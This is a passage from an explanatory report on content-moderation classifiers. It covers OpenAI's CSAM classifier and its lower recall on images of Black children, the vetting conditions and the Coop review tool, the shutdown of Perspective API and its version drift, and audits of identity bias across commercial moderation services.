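| Total | 360 | 90 |

Precision is 72% for high-confidence flags and 25% for all flags, while recall is 90%. The three partners' percentages do not support the conclusion that the classifier worked best at SafetyKit and worst at invideo AI, although ranking them would give that order.

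ROOST credits OpenAI with explaining in the card why a classifier's precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from its precision in real traffic. One reason is that abuse images are rare. In a hypothetical case where one image in 100,000 shows abuse, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, reviewers would have to check more than 100 flagged images for each abuse image they found. OpenAI cautions that its ChatGPT results may not hold for other services.

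### Images of Black children

The most troubling result in the card is about race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others. If real traffic resembles the test, sites that rely on this classifier will be two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abuse image of a Black child as one of a child from another group.

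How well the result generalizes depends on how many images the test had in each group and how accurate the tags were. The tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues object that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. A test that used skin tone might find a different gap. Still, the 23-point gap OpenAI found in its own test is large.

Developers have no simple remedy. They could lower the threshold for every image, which would catch more abuse in all groups but also send more harmless images to reviewers. Lowering it only for images of Black children would require sorting users' pictures by race first. Developers could also add a second classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues expect models trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, to perform differently. A second classifier might therefore catch some of the abuse that the first misses,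 but nobody can calculate how much without performance figures for both.

OpenAI depends on third parties for its data, so it may not be able to fix the problem alone. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the company should still investigate the causes and demonstrate an improvement.

### Conditions of access and Coop

Organisations must apply to OpenAI for access. ROOST explains that, to be approved, applicants need a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, and that other free tools for detecting new CSAM have the same requirements.

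Human review is necessary because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a score alone cannot establish that an image is CSAM. A parent's photo of a toddler in the bath could receive a high score, and a site that reported every flag automatically could send that parent's name to the authorities. At fal, reviewers found that more than a quarter of the high-confidence flags they looked at were not new CSAM.

Many small sites have nowhere to do this work. ROOST's answer is Coop, a free review tool that organisations run on their own servers. It provides queues for reviewers, automated enforcement rules, appeals and built-in reporting to NCMEC. OpenAI's classifier was available in Coop from the day of its release, alongside hash matching and Google's Content Safety API. A site could use them in this order:

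1. Hash matching compares each upload with lists of known images.
2. The classifier scores the uploads that did not match.
3. Images that score above the site's threshold go to a trained reviewer.
4. The reviewer decides, and reports suspected CSAM to NCMEC through Coop.

ROOST says that organisations of any size can now detect, review and report CSAM without paying for any part of the process, but only the software is free. Companies still need people to look at the images, and OpenAI tells them in its guidance to invest in training, support and a well-being programme for these reviewers. It also tells them to write down who reviews reports, who handles urgent cases and who can take action against users. A two-person company may find it harder to meet these demands than to pay for a classifier.

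The conditions therefore exclude some of the sites that need help most. Admitting sites that have no reviewer would be worse, because they would have to either ignore the classifier's flags or report them unchecked. A shared team of trained reviewers would be a better way to help small sites than looser access rules.

Wider access will also make the statistics harder to interpret. ROOST expects that reports may rise as more organisations use better tools, even if the amount of abuse does not. A jump in NCMEC's figures for 2027 could mean only that more companies had started looking for abuse images.

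### What Thorn and Google disclose

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new CSAM. Platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use nearly always name Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. Thorn sells hash matching for known images and a separate classifier, Safer Predict, for new ones. The moderation company Hive also offers Thorn's classifier to its customers.

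| | OpenAI | Thorn, through Hive | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the result | Score for CSAM, and a signal for AI-generated CSAM | Scores for CSAM, pornography and other content, which add up to 1 | Priority for review |
| Input | Images; OpenAI has not tested video | Images and video | Images and video |
| Published model card | Yes | No | No |

Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a service that converts each file into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. The service then permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding, so Hive never stores the illegal image. In the sample reply in Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference*, an image scores 0.98 for CSAM and 0.01 for each of the other classes. The separate pornography score is useful to a reviewer because an image that scores 0.5 for both CSAM and pornography is probably sexual, and the doubt is probably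 about the person's age.

Google's service instead returns a priority, which is enough to sort a queue. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that a higher priority means the image or video is more likely to contain CSAM.

An engineer can learn from these documents how to connect to a classifier but not how often it is wrong. François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that engineers usually could not find out whether a product had learned from real abuse images or used the proxy method. They said organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they cannot evaluate them. OpenAI's card is the first for any CSAM classifier, so nobody can tell whether Thorn's and Google's classifiers have a smaller racial gap, a larger one or none.

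### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the card advances child safety independently of the classifier. Safety teams can use the error rates to set thresholds and decide which images need a human reviewer. Researchers and funders can see which problems need work. If other companies publish similar cards, the field can agree on common measures and track whether detection is improving. They add that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition.

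The argument is persuasive on thresholds and review, which depend directly on error rates, but more speculative where it relies on other companies. Publishing has made OpenAI the only provider with a documented failure to protect Black children, although its rivals may do worse. François and colleagues call this the "tragedy of first movers", because nobody wants to publish imperfect results when there are no others to compare them with. Buyers can add little pressure, since they have few products to choose from. Coop applies some by displaying a model card for every outside tool it connects to, with blank fields if the maker has supplied nothing.

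Some of the praise comes from people with a stake in the release. François, who co-wrote both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, OpenAI's launch partner. But she and her colleagues had called for model cards months before OpenAI published one, and their November article gives prominence to the racial gap.

The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps offenders. François and colleagues reply that security experts have long rejected relying on secrecy alone, because attackers find weaknesses for themselves. They recommend several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

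Open access to a classifier is riskier than publishing information about its accuracy. An offender who could submit images freely would learn exactly which changes lowered the score, and vetting prevents most of that. A published recall of 61.3% is far less useful to an offender. Some accuracy information could still be misused because it identifies a group whose images the classifier is more likely to miss, but safety teams need the same information to compensate for that weakness. Secrecy can also harm children. François and colleagues say that a lack of technical transparency has halted a number of child safety programmes in the EU.

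Secrecy goes further for nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic runs it on conversations with its model, Claude. The company said it would share the approach with other AI labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it did not offer the classifier to ordinary developers. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure because the expertise needed to write realistic dangerous questions is partly secret.

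Limiting access to labs and governments makes sense there, because the main worry is what someone might learn from a powerful model, and a handful of labs run the most powerful models. Abuse images can turn up on any site that accepts uploads, so the same limit on a CSAM classifier would keep it from most of the sites that need it.

Vetting controls who may use a classifier, but it does not ensure that anyone independent tests it. The test results in OpenAI's card and announcement come from the company or from partners that had early access. François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers to allow independent testing. A trusted organisation would hold a verified set of abuse images on the server. Developers would submit their models and receive error rates by type of content and demographic group, without needing to possess or see the images. Hospitals and researchers already use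 similar arrangements for private medical data.

NCMEC, one of the two hosts that François and colleagues suggest, is an obvious choice, but it helped to build OpenAI's classifier. If its test images came from the same case files as OpenAI's training data, the test could favour OpenAI over a rival that had trained on British cases. The other suggested host, the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, could run a parallel test on its own images. In its card, OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research, led by the scientist Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

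## The case for independent ownership: lessons from Perspective API

Independent testing can show how often a company's classifier is wrong, but the company can still change the classifier or withdraw it. On 31 December 2026, after almost ten years, Google will shut down Perspective API, which scores online comments for "toxicity" and became the standard tool for research on abusive language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) argues from this case that a research field should build and govern the measuring tools it depends on.

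They write mainly about researchers. Their argument matters to developers too, because OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free and also belongs to one company.

### Ten years of Perspective

Perspective comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that began in 2010 as Google Ideas. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's developers and women who had faced organised harassment during the Gamergate campaign. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators can't keep up with the volume of comments. They trained their first models partly on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The New York Times shared 16 million comments and its moderators' decisions on them, which Jigsaw used for a separate set of models.

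Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017. It scored text for toxicity and other attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. It was free for approved applicants, replied in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Fortune (2017) reported that hundreds of publishers were experimenting with it within months of its launch. By 2021, Jigsaw was reporting 500 million requests a day. The New York Times used the scores to sort comments for its moderators, which let it open more articles to comments.

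Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the project. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service is ending and that Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another one. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and for higher usage limits only until February 2026, so a research team that learned of the closure in the summer had to score its archive within its existing limit.

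Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool like this has fallen, and its own mission has changed. The point about demand is plausible, since staff at Discourse, which makes forum software with a Perspective plug-in, have recommended that users move to general-purpose language models. Such models can apply a written policy fairly well, as the tests on Bluesky posts showed, but they usually cost money for each message and can't reproduce the scores in ten years of published research.

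### What researchers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they obtained the full text of 397 papers and found that 229 had used or studied Perspective. They found another 12 by following citations, which brought the total to 241:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
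| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, Perspective was the measuring instrument, so any mistakes it made became part of the findings.

One researcher sorted all the papers by hand, and a language model checked the results. The two agreed in 97.2% of cases on whether a paper used Perspective, but in only 80.3% on what the paper used it for. The count of papers that used Perspective is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by purpose. The count is probably too low, though, because the researchers could not retrieve 57 of the papers they wanted to read.

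Perspective was popular partly out of habit. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023), a study of political posts on Twitter, adopted Perspective's definition of toxicity because so many earlier studies had used it. Each study that used the definition gave later researchers a stronger reason to use it too.

### What a toxicity score meant

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. The people who labelled the training data received a looser rule, under which either condition was enough. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, also covered comments "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave".

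Two invented comments could both be toxic under the labelling instructions, though neither is toxic by the public definition. "That referee is a blithering idiot" is rude but is unlikely to drive anyone off a football forum, while "Most newcomers find this group too difficult and give up" is polite but may well make a newcomer leave. A researcher who treated a high score as evidence that a comment silences people would be wrong about the first comment.

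Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on those feeds. This is weaker evidence against Jigsaw's definition than they suggest, because a toxic post can keep most readers scrolling and still make the person it targets leave the conversation.

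The scores were no clearer than the definition. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw had normalised the scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If 80% of comments with a score of 0.8 were toxic in that dataset, only about 17% of comments with that score would be toxic on a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* also found that only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective about content that it rated 90% likely to be toxic.

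Researchers often used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility. The highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier would get that F1 if it caught half the uncivil tweets and a quarter of its flags were correct.

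No other threshold would have given a better result. Even allowing for the effect of rarity on F1, 0.33 is too low to support claims about individual tweets. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) also reported discouraging results from an earlier test on American broadcast news. The correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings was 0.51 for short segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

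*Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020) reported a more favourable result. People who admitted to being uncivil online also tended to post content that Perspective identified as uncivil. Two of the four researchers had worked on Perspective, including the founder of the team behind it. The result is compatible with the other findings, because mistakes about single messages may partly cancel out over everything a person posts. Perspective may therefore have been reasonable for comparing groups of people while being poor at judging individual tweets.

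### The same sentences, scored again

Language changes, so a toxicity classifier needs retraining. At first, Jigsaw gave its models version numbers, and it released the sixth version of the toxicity model in August 2018. But users could not request an older version, and Jigsaw told them it could not announce every update.

To find out how much this mattered, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent old text through the service again. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first part of each sentence, the prompt, and use Perspective to score the continuation that the model writes. The makers of the collection had also scored the sentences with Perspective, and chose 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Pozzobon and colleagues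 counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5:

| | Original scores, 2020 | New scores, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but the fall calculated from their own counts is 46%.

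Many of the changes were clearly improvements. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for several prompts with obvious swearing rose from below 0.3 to above 0.6. Newspapers that used Perspective to sort comments would have welcomed the new model, but researchers comparing results from different years also needed the old one, which Jigsaw did not provide.

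The effect on comparisons between language models was considerable. HELM, a public benchmark run from Stanford, added models over time and kept each one's original toxicity results. In April 2023, about six months after HELM launched, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models. The main toxicity measure changed for 13 of them and the ranking changed for 24, since a model whose score improves can push down others whose scores stay the same. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its output was the same. The least toxic models hardly moved.

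New methods for making models less toxic could also look better than they were. The paper on one such method, UDDIA, compared its results with rivals' results copied from an earlier paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA output a few months after publication, and its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Once they had rescored the rivals' output too, UDDIA did worse relative to its rivals than in the published comparison.

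They advise researchers to rescore old text before comparing anything with it. Benchmark maintainers should keep a fixed control set of sentences and rescore it each time they add a model. A change in the scores means that the classifier has changed. Developers who use an endpoint's "latest" version could do the same with a few hundred saved messages. Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective itself after 31 December.

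### One tool as filter and examiner

Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew that companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to reduce harmful training data and to evaluate their models' output (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*). She warned that it was easy to remove too much. Some groups face so much abuse online that a filter can also delete a lot of ordinary discussion about them.

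If the same classifier then tests the model, it can't reveal this damage and may even reward it. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless text about gay life and 1% of other harmless text. Two models write nothing toxic at all, but one trained on filtered data and has learned to avoid the subject (all the figures are invented):

| | Trained on unfiltered data | Trained on filtered data |
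|---|---|---|
| Answers about gay life | 5% | 1% |
| Answers that the classifier flags | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The filtered model appears to be about 40% less toxic. In fact it is no safer, only less willing to discuss a harmless subject.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop in training labels. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label examples of toxic text, trained classifiers and other systems on those labels, and then evaluated those systems with Perspective. If a system had learned Perspective's mistakes, this evaluation would count them as correct.

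This explains how the problem arises but not how large it is. Hartmann and colleagues say their claim rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers, and they leave measurement to others. Filtering also removes real abuse, so some of the improvement in models' scores must come from that. To separate the two effects, researchers need human labels or a classifier with unrelated training data. Likewise, a forum that trains a small classifier on verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard should not use gpt-oss-safeguard to evaluate that classifier.

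### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues propose five technical and five governance requirements, each in response to a failure they found:

| What went wrong | Requirement | What a successor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers could not repeat old results | Reproducibility | Give each release a version that people can cite |
| The meaning of "toxic" was vague | Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
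| The classifier misjudged speech about identity | Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Scores did not reflect agreement between people | Uncertainty | Report how far annotators agree, not how confident the model is |
| Performance varied by language | Multilinguality | Test each language and publish the results separately |
| One company controlled the tool, which also judged models trained on its labels | Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
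| Outsiders could not trace errors to their causes | Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labelling rules to audit |
| Averaging hid disagreements about toxicity | Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and record where they disagree |
| Systematic errors went undetected | Accountability | Let independent auditors publish what they find, and publish the fixes |
| The service depended on one funder | Sustainability | Spread the cost across institutions |

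Some of these would take little effort. At least ten people rated each comment in Perspective's original training data, so Jigsaw could have reported how much they disagreed instead of combining their ratings into one label. Transparency would have helped in cases like *Toxic Bias* (2023), which found unusually high scores for German text but could not examine the cause because the model was proprietary.

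Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirements. They say that OpenAI's endpoint meets neither, because of its fixed taxonomy and its "latest" alias. Their judgment on reproducibility is too harsh, since researchers can cite the dated version instead of the alias. The deeper problem is that OpenAI can retire that version and nobody else has a copy.

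They give open-weight models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma some credit for accepting a definition of harm in the prompt. But they object that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and that people keep no better track of prompts than Jigsaw did of its models. This may be too generous to Llama Guard, which did badly with Bluesky's policy. The objection about prompts is easier to answer, because a research team can publish its prompt and keep a copy of the model. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages.

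A revised version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) shows how much researchers can do without owning a classifier. It scores politicians' tweets from 0 to 3 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and publishes the full instructions, the run date and the exact model version. Readers can judge the definition and repeat the measurement as long as OpenAI offers that version. With an open-weight model they could repeat it indefinitely, which is why Hartmann and colleagues recommend such models until a proper successor exists.

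### Money, privacy and a fair comparison

The proposal's main weakness is funding. A toxicity classifier needs new data and new tests as language changes, but research grants usually end after a few years. Hartmann and colleagues admit that there is no lasting way to fund this work, and they don't estimate its cost. They propose that three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, set up a permanent working group with its own funding. ROOST already has several backers, but they include Google and OpenAI, whose models an independent classifier would have to evaluate.

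Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy. To consider context, the classifier would need data on who is speaking, who the target is and what they said before. To explain its biases, its makers would have to publish information about the annotators. Both add to the personal data to protect, much of it about people who already face abuse. A successor could accept context only when a site chooses to send it, and could publish annotators' details only as totals for large groups, but it would be somewhat less accurate and its biases would be somewhat harder to trace.

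Independent ownership does not guarantee a better classifier. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective, despite its faults, outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions. Jigsaw had Google's computers and millions of comments from large publishers. Rieder and Skop are more hopeful, concluding from the same history that a small team can build a working service with the right partners. They suggest that public institutions, civil society groups or industry alliances could offer competing classifiers for websites to choose from.

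Jigsaw was also unusually open. It published research papers, datasets, code and an account of its own model's bias. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* uses Perspective's false positives as a lesson for programmers. Critics found many faults partly because Jigsaw had published so much, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. Jigsaw's power to change the model without notice and then shut it down is therefore a stronger argument for independent ownership than Perspective's error rate.

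### A precedent for handing it over

Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its models for each language, its labelling guidelines and the remaining data on how scores were distributed. They would also like it to fund a successor for a time or hand the project to a group that can maintain it. The request covers only what Jigsaw has the right to release, which may not be everything, since some of the training data belongs to partners such as The New York Times. Jigsaw's closure notice mentions neither a release nor a handover, and as of early December 2026 it is unclear whether the company will agree.

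Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench to MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains AI benchmarks, instead of shutting it down. Dynabench is a platform where people write examples that fool AI models, and those examples become new tests. MLCommons is legally a US trade association, so it is independent of any one company but not of the industry.

Dynabench is a better model for preserving Perspective as a research tool than for keeping the whole service running. Researchers need old versions that never change, and they can run them slowly on their own machines. Serving websites costs far more because they need a current version that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. A new owner could start with the old versions and leave live moderation to others.

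In case no handover happens, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, with the date of each request in place of a version number. To protect privacy and respect the datasets' licences, they released only the scores and record numbers, so users have to fetch the text from its original source, where some of it may no longer exist. Anyone who builds a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective. But the archive can't score new text, so researchers who want to extend a ten-year series of Perspective scores into 2027 will have to start again with a different tool.

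## How evenly the classifiers treat groups, languages and kinds of speech

In 2024, while Perspective was still running normally, researchers in Germany sent more than five million queries to it and four other services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google Cloud's text moderation, Amazon Comprehend and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examines where these services over-moderate or under-moderate speech about particular groups, and why. The Amazon and Microsoft products are separate from Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety, so the results do not apply to those.

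The auditors used four public datasets in which people or earlier researchers had already labelled each text as hateful or not:

| Dataset | Texts | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 50,000 | Long comments, mostly open hate |
| HateXplain | 14,000 | Short posts, mostly open hate |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | 33,000 | Real posts with implied stereotypes |
| ToxiGen | 7,800 | Partly machine-written, implied hate |

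Implicit hate disparages a group without slurs or threats. For example, one sentence in the ToxiGen dataset links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without mentioning race.

### Error rates and ROC AUC

For each service, the auditors calculated error rates and ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. ROC AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

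Unlike AUPRC, the measure OpenAI reports, ROC AUC does not depend on how rare harmful messages are. For example, a classifier might score ten messages and give the two harmful ones the highest and third-highest scores. The harmful message scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, so ROC AUC is 0.94. AUPRC is 0.83. If each harmless message appeared ten times, ROC AUC would still be 0.94, but AUPRC would fall to 0.58. ROC AUC is therefore better for comparing datasets with different shares of harmful messages, but worse for showing a developer how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

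| | Civil Comments: ROC AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate | ToxiGen: ROC AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.974 | 7.5% | 8.1% | 0.792 | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Perspective | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.829 | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | 0.817 | 20.4% | 28.1% | 0.670 | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google | 0.674 | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.650 | 39.1% | 35.5% |

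The table leaves out OpenAI's results on ToxiGen because the published error rates contradict the published accuracy. On SBIC, the other dataset of implied hate, OpenAI's endpoint missed 53.4% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

Perspective missed about a fifth of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and three-quarters of those in ToxiGen. The implied hate in ToxiGen is harder to detect, but Civil Comments was also an unusually easy test for Perspective, because Jigsaw had published that dataset. Jigsaw's model cards gave ROC AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, a level the auditors could reproduce only on Civil Comments. Amazon's classifier came close to a perfect result on the same dataset, and Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected in *Watching the Watchers*, a preliminary audit of four of the services, that Amazon had trained it on those comments.

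Google's service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments. The auditors' choices may explain part of that, since Google supplies no threshold and they had to decide which of its categories counted as hate. But Google's service also had the lowest ROC AUC on Civil Comments, and that measure doesn't depend on a threshold. In the preliminary audit, the pattern held across several choices of category, although Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer could not entirely rule out a mistake of their own.

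### Results for eight groups

To compare groups, the auditors used a "pinned" ROC AUC. They built a test set for each group in which half the texts were about that group and the other half came at random from the whole dataset. A service does badly if it ranks the group's texts poorly, or if it scores them all too high or too low compared with everyone else's. These are the results on Civil Comments for six of the eight groups:

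| | Female | Disabled | Jewish | Muslim | Black | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Perspective | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Microsoft | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Google | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Every service except Google's had its two lowest results, out of eight, on texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. (The auditors write that the services moderated texts about Black people more accurately than most, but these results do not support that.) The services were especially likely to flag harmless speech about both groups. For texts about disabled, Asian and Latinx people, the more common problem was that the services missed hate.

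The most extreme case was Google's service on the ToxiGen dataset. Half of the 400 sentences about Jewish people were hateful, but the service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Such gaps do not prove that a classifier reacts to the group itself, because the texts about one group may be harder to judge, or the people who labelled them may have made more mistakes. The auditors designed their second experiment to avoid both problems.

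### Swapping one group for another

The auditors took a sentence, replaced a word for a dominant group with a word for a marginalised one, and compared the two scores. If "my straight neighbour is moving out" scores 0.05 and the same sentence with "gay" scores 0.30 (an invented example), only the swapped word can explain the difference. They used 34 word pairs to produce 25,738 sentence pairs from artificial templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

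Most words for marginalised groups raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in every service and sample. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Words for Latinx people mostly lowered the score slightly compared with "white", which fits the finding that the services often miss hate against them.

Words that refer to women and Black people had fairly small effects. The poor results for Civil Comments texts about Black people are therefore probably due more to other features of those texts than to the group's name. Dialect could be one of them, as the auditors found that the services wrongly flagged some African-American English.

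OpenAI's endpoint was the least biased service in this experiment. Amazon's had the best results on Civil Comments but also the strongest bias, which was against words for Muslim and Jewish people. A developer who chose a service by overall accuracy could easily have picked the one that reacted most to the word "Muslim".

The auditors also found a likely reason for the bias. In HateXplain, people had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral identity words. A classifier trained on data like this can do well by treating the word itself as a sign of hate.

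### Which words push a score up

For the third experiment, the auditors used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among the words of a text. The calculation comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text 0.05, "gay" alone 0.45, "neighbours" alone 0.05 and "gay neighbours" 0.55 (again invented). Adding "gay" first raises the score by 0.40, and adding it second raises it by 0.50, so its share is the average, 0.45. By the same calculation, the share of "neighbours" is 0.05. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.55.

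SHAP needs many more queries for longer sentences, because it tests each word with and without many combinations of the others. The auditors therefore applied it only to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain, which still took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft.

In harmless ToxiGen sentences that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, the five words that contributed most to the score were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 words were identity words. In hateful sentences that the services missed, positive words such as "lucky" and "health" tended to lower the score.

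Two of the auditors then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. These are some of the types of false positive, as a share of each service's total:

| | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
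| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Hateful after all, in the auditors' view | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |

Counter-speech is a reply that challenges hate, often by repeating some of its words. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use for themselves. Both appear among the mistakes, but the table doesn't show how often the services flag them. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed slurs could mean it handles them well or that few turned up in the sample. To find out, someone would have to collect reclaimed slurs separately and count how many Perspective flags.

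As a check on the audit, the last row shows how the two readers assessed OpenAI's apparent false positives. They judged about a tenth to be correct flags on mislabelled texts and were unsure about another 13%. Their agreement with each other was only fair to good (Cohen's kappa was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Better labels would not fully settle which flags are correct, because members of a group also disagree about its reclaimed words. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation does not capture those differences.

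### A later test of OpenAI's current model

The auditors sent their queries between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released its current moderation model that September. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested the new model together with Mistral's endpoint, Perspective and four general-purpose language models. They generated more than 1.3 million English sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with the same set of phrases, so any difference in the groups' average scores comes from the name.

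| Average score for hateful sentences | OpenAI | Mistral | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Christians | 0.814 | 0.970 | 0.588 |
| About "woke people" | 0.417 | 0.943 | 0.508 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave much lower scores when the target was "woke people", partly because OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but not political views. Mistral's endpoint gave the two targets nearly the same scores.

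Fasching and Lelkes also worked out thresholds that the two companies do not publish. OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag hate at scores above about 0.40, and Mistral's at scores above 0.629, whatever the group. But the scores varied by group. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored, on average, barely above OpenAI's threshold, so many presumably fell below it and went unflagged.

OpenAI's model gave friendly sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for Mistral and Perspective. It gave friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan 0.03, while Mistral's endpoint gave them more than 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false positives. Many moderators would disagree, since they would want praise for the Klan to be flagged.

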